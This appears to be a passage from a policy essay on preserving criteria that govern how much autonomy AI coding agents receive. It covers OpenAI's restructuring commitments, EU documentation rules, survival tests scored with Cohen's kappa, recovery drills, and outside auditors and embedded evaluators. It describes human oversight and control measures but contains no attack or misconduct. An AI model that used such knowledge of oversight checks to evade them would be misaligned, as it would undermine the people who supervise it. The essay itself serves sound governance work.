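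Both attorneys general let it proceed that October, after OpenAI made a series of commitments. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about a quarter in the new public benefit corporation. It has the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

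The Foundation's power to stop a release is more direct than any power the Long-Term Benefit Trust has through its shares. But at the time of the restructuring, the same people held most of the seats on the Foundation's board and the company's board, so the Foundation's board would mostly have been overruling its own members. The commitments required at least some separation between the two boards.

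The attorneys general make the larger difference, because they can object even when everybody inside OpenAI agrees. At Anthropic, a deal between the founders, employees and trustees might leave nobody with both the right and the motive to go to court. But attorneys general can also agree to release OpenAI from a commitment. They have other work, and voters in both states can replace them with people who care less about AI.

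These commitments protect the people and committees who could enforce a criterion for giving an AI system more autonomy, but none of them contains such a criterion. To use that protection, OpenAI would have to write an autonomy schedule and require the committee's approval to loosen it.

### Documents that European law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act addresses a narrower problem, the loss of a provider's documents. *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* explains that Article 18 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain records for ten years after placing a system on the market or putting it into service. These include the technical documentation, quality management documents and the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. They also include any decisions by the outside bodies that assess some systems, according to Mishcon de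 Reya's *Article 18*.

The article also requires each member state to set conditions for keeping a provider's documents available to national authorities for the full ten years, even if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. How well this works will depend on each country's rules.

High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI in some regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. A coding agent that edits help pages isn't normally high-risk. General-purpose models such as Claude have separate documentation rules, although a high-risk system may use such a model.

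These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the first group, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then can get a grace period.

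Part of an autonomy schedule could belong in the technical documentation, though Article 18 doesn't mention such schedules. The documentation must cover human oversight and any changes the provider has planned in advance. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and plans to let the software reject some of them without human review once it passes a trial. The limits on the software and the planned change would probably have to go into the documentation. The company could add its reasons and the alternatives it rejected, and the authorities could then consult them even if the company went bankrupt.

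A buyer wouldn't automatically receive that file, because the article only requires that documents be kept available to authorities. Under another part of the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must give it the necessary information. A bankrupt provider may have nobody left to supply it, so the buyer should obtain the technical documentation and the autonomy schedule before the sale closes.

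## Testing whether the schedule would survive

A buyer who gets every document before the sale closes may still be unable to use them. The company can check this in advance with a survival test, in which newcomers work only from the surviving records, with no author to correct them.

### Running the test

Suppose the two engineers who wrote the coding company's schedule still work there. The head of quality, who organizes the test, collects 40 requests to promote an agent, some real and some invented. Past requests alone aren't enough, because most were probably ordinary cases that the company approved. Invented ones can cover things that haven't happened yet, such as a deciding authority whose post no longer exists, or a trial whose count starts the day after a bad merge. About half of the 40 should be requests that the head of quality expects the engineers to refuse.

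The authors decide all 40 cases in private. Each author first works alone and writes down a reason for each decision. They then settle any differences and seal their answers. They need to mark the cases on which they disagreed, since a newcomer can't be expected to find a meaning that the authors don't share.

Three people from outside the team then decide the same cases, also separately, and the majority decision counts. They get only a copy of the escrow deposit. The deposit includes past decisions, so the organizer has to remove the ones used in the test, or the newcomers could look up the answers. They may not contact the authors, but they should write down every question they would have asked.

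At 15 minutes a case, five people need 50 hours in total, which costs $4,000 at $80 an hour. Full review of the help pages costs far more, roughly $70,000 a year.

### Scoring 40 cases

Suppose the authors and the newcomers each approve 20 promotions, and they agree on 32 of the 40:

| | Newcomers approve | Newcomers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors approve** | 16 | 4 |
| **Authors refuse** | 4 | 16 |

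The raw agreement is 32/40, or 80 percent. Some of that would happen by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both groups kept their approval rates but picked cases at random, they would both approve 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the cases and both refuse another 25 percent, so they would agree on half by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the newcomers achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the statisticians who drew it up in 1977 admitted that its divisions were arbitrary.

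The correction matters most when most of the cases get the same decision. If the authors had approved 36 of the 40, newcomers who approved all 40 without reading them would agree with the authors 90 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Kappa has a serious gap for this purpose, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. With the authors' answers split evenly, any group that disagrees on eight cases gets the same score. The last column counts a wrong approval as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal (the ten is invented):

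| Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Agreement | Kappa | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80% | 0.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 44 |
| 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.6 | 80 |

When newcomers wrongly refuse a promotion, engineers keep reading changes they could have skipped. That costs money, and whoever wanted the promotion will complain, so somebody will probably look at the decision again. A wrong approval removes a constraint and makes work easier, which leaves nobody with a reason to complain until a customer finds the harm. The schedule exists mainly to prevent wrong approvals, so the company should report the two counts separately and look at the wrong approvals first.

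The numbers are also rough. With 40 cases, the 95 percent range for a kappa of 0.6 runs from about 0.35 to 0.85. The newcomers approved 4 of the 20 promotions that the authors refused, but the true rate for similar cases could be as high as 40 percent. Even if they had approved none, the rate could still be as high as 14 percent, as with the 20 cases in a handover. Getting that limit below 5 percent would take 59 refused cases without a wrong approval. The score is therefore weak evidence that the schedule would survive, and the test is mainly useful for finding entries that need work.

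### Repairing the entries

The four wrong approvals might look like this:

| Case | Why the authors refused | Why the newcomers approved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of the 2,995 clean merges fix the same typing error | They amount to one case | The total is right | Explain how to count batches |
| The vendor changed the model but kept its name | The record belongs to a different system | The release is still 3.2 | Require the vendor to report every change |
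| A help page gained a chat box | Customers may type account numbers into it | Nobody calls a chat box a form | Define a form as anything customers can type into |
| One engineer approved 300 changes in an afternoon | Nobody reads that fast | Every change has an approval | Limit the number of reviews a day |

The 32 agreements also need checking, because the two groups may have refused the same request for different reasons. For example, the authors may have refused because the model had changed, and the newcomers because the trial was two merges short. In that case, they would have disagreed if the trial had been complete.

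"Wrong" here means only that the newcomers differed from the authors, who can also be mistaken. If the newcomers have the better argument, accepting it changes the criterion and has to go through the amendment rules. Otherwise, people could easily use a survival test to loosen a rule and call the change a clarification.

After the repairs, the company needs to test the schedule with new cases and new people. Repeating the same eight cases would show only that the entries now contain the answers to them. A small company will soon run out of people new to the schedule and may have to borrow some from its outside evaluator. An AI model could do a rehearsal first with little effort and would probably catch undefined terms, but its agreement with the authors is weak evidence about what a hurried manager would decide.

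A yearly test seems enough in quiet times. The company should also repeat it after an author leaves, after a reorganization, and when it changes the model or the review tool. If the company expects a sale, it should run the test while the authors are still there to repair what fails.

### Two shorter drills

A **restoration drill** checks whether somebody could rebuild the schedule from its deposit. The organizer picks a past date and gives a person outside the team one working day to open the deposit with the key held outside the company, work out which version applied on that date, and recalculate one promotion from the log. Then that person loads the latest levels into a test copy of the permission system and compares them with the live levels.

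Disaster recovery specialists measure how long a restoration takes and how much recent material it loses, and both measures are useful here. The time limit should depend on how long the company could tolerate keeping its agents at the strictest level while it waits. The loss should be small, since the company makes a deposit after every promotion, demotion or amendment. If the drill restores a permission the company has withdrawn, somebody missed a deposit, and a real successor would have given the agent that permission again.

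A **tracing drill** starts from the live system, because starting from the documents would miss any permission without an entry in the schedule. The organizer picks permissions at random and gives someone half an hour to trace each one to its entry, the evidence, the person who approved it and the reason for the threshold. They also check that the approver held the right office on the day of approval.

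The weekly software comparison already checks that every permission has an entry. In the drill, a person checks whether the entry can be traced to a valid approval, so the company can check only a sample. If 10 of its 200 permissions have no valid approval, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about two times in three. When somebody can't complete a trace, the permission should go back to human approval until they can.

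| Exercise | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Survival test | Strangers can reach most of the authors' decisions from the records | Rare cases nobody thought of; the skill of spotting a bad change; whether the authors were right |
| Restoration drill | The deposit opens and is complete enough to rebuild the settings | Whether the escrow agent would release it in a dispute; whether anyone understands it |
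| Tracing drill | The sampled permissions have a reason and a proper approver | Permissions outside the sample; whether the reason is good |

None of them tests whether a successor would want to comply. The newcomers gain nothing by approving a promotion, while a buyer saves the cost of review. The organizer can imitate some of that pressure by giving one group a memo from an invented chief executive who wants the promotion by Friday. If that group approves more cases than a group without the memo, the entries are too easy to interpret loosely. The memo puts much less pressure on people than a real budget would.

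### Evidence that such tests help

No study appears to have tested whether exercises like these keep a safety criterion in force. The closest evidence comes from computer backups and medicine.

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted most of its main database by mistake. The scheduled backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and mail servers had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered because an engineer happened to have copied the database about six hours earlier, but it lost the changes customers had made since then. GitLab later found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. A restoration drill would almost certainly have found the fault. But one case can't show how often drills prevent losses, and a restored database either works or doesn't, which isn't true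 of a criterion.

Safety assessors can disagree even when they use the same method. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, 14 trained doctors reviewed 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals, using a structured form to judge whether better care could have prevented each one. The reliability of their ratings was 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Judging a death is harder than counting harmful merges, so assessors using a schedule should agree more. But the result is a good reason to measure how much the schedule's authors agree with each other before blaming newcomers for disagreements.

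### Following a procedure that no longer makes sense

An outsider can check whether a company followed its schedule, or whether the schedule's criteria are still any good. A company can follow its schedule closely even when the criteria are no longer good.

Suppose the coding company's agent used to merge 100 changes a week and now merges 1,000. It completes a clean trial of 2,995 changes, the head of engineering signs the promotion, and every field is filled in. A reviewer who checked only the procedure would approve the promotion. But the authors chose the limit because it would allow about five bad pages a year, and at the new volume it allows 52.

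With the rationale record, someone who isn't an expert can do this second check. The reviewer lists each factual claim in the record, such as the weekly number of merges, and checks whether it is still true. A false claim doesn't prove that the criterion is wrong, but somebody has to justify the criterion again. Such a check might also have helped with the Nimrod safety case, where people produced the paperwork without doing the thinking.

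### Who can check from outside

Anthropic promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the board followed the proper procedure in approving a narrower threshold without asking whether narrowing it was wise.

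The policy also provides for outside reviewers, who do examine the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports. They assess the strength of the analysis, publish their disagreements and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days. It must get such a review only when a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall level of risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

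**Embedded evaluators** work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss many risks, because those risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Under an autonomy schedule, for example, an embedded evaluator can see whether engineers still read the agent's changes, which testing the agent alone wouldn't show.

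Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive embedded access and would publish its risk assessments. The consultancy Accenture is another evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Funding is also unsettled.

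Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. As evidence of the social ties, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure. The point about authority seems right. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government authority. METR can still publish what it finds, which makes it harder for Anthropic to drop a criterion quietly. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators and auditing part of federal law, which could give evaluators the authority they lack.

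On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm. The same restriction would be a problem for testing an autonomy schedule, because assessors learn the unwritten meaning of a criterion by talking to people.

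**Illinois's** SB 315, signed in July 2026, covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. Its engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports material departures from the law's requirements, along with the reasons for them. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them real power, so a good auditor should notice an office that lacks such power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

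The audit mostly checks compliance. The law obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor could find that a developer had ignored a criterion, but has no clear duty to say that the criterion is out of date. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) expects more, including judgments about whether safeguards work. The industry group TechNet objected to such judgments, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes its representative's worry about "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Regulators could find out how subjective the judgments are by giving two auditors the same file and comparing their answers, as in a survival test.

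The **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is broader but less binding. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

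According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Once a control's designers have left, an auditor can assess this only if the designers wrote down what they intended.

| Check | Could it find a skipped procedure? | Could it find an outdated criterion? |
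|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Yes, for the main procedures | Not its purpose |
| External review of Anthropic's risk reports | Sometimes | Yes, for the risks in the report |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, where their access reaches | If their agreement covers it |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes, for duties under the law | Only indirectly |
| Accord auditor | Probably | Only if the original intention is on record |

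None of these checks would apply to the coding company, because it is too small and its help pages can't cause a catastrophe, so it has to arrange its own. The evaluator who holds the escrow rights could supply the newcomers for the yearly survival test, trace 20 permissions on the same visit, and review the claims in the rationale record. The contract should let the evaluator choose the permissions and some of the cases, and publish the number of wrong approvals.
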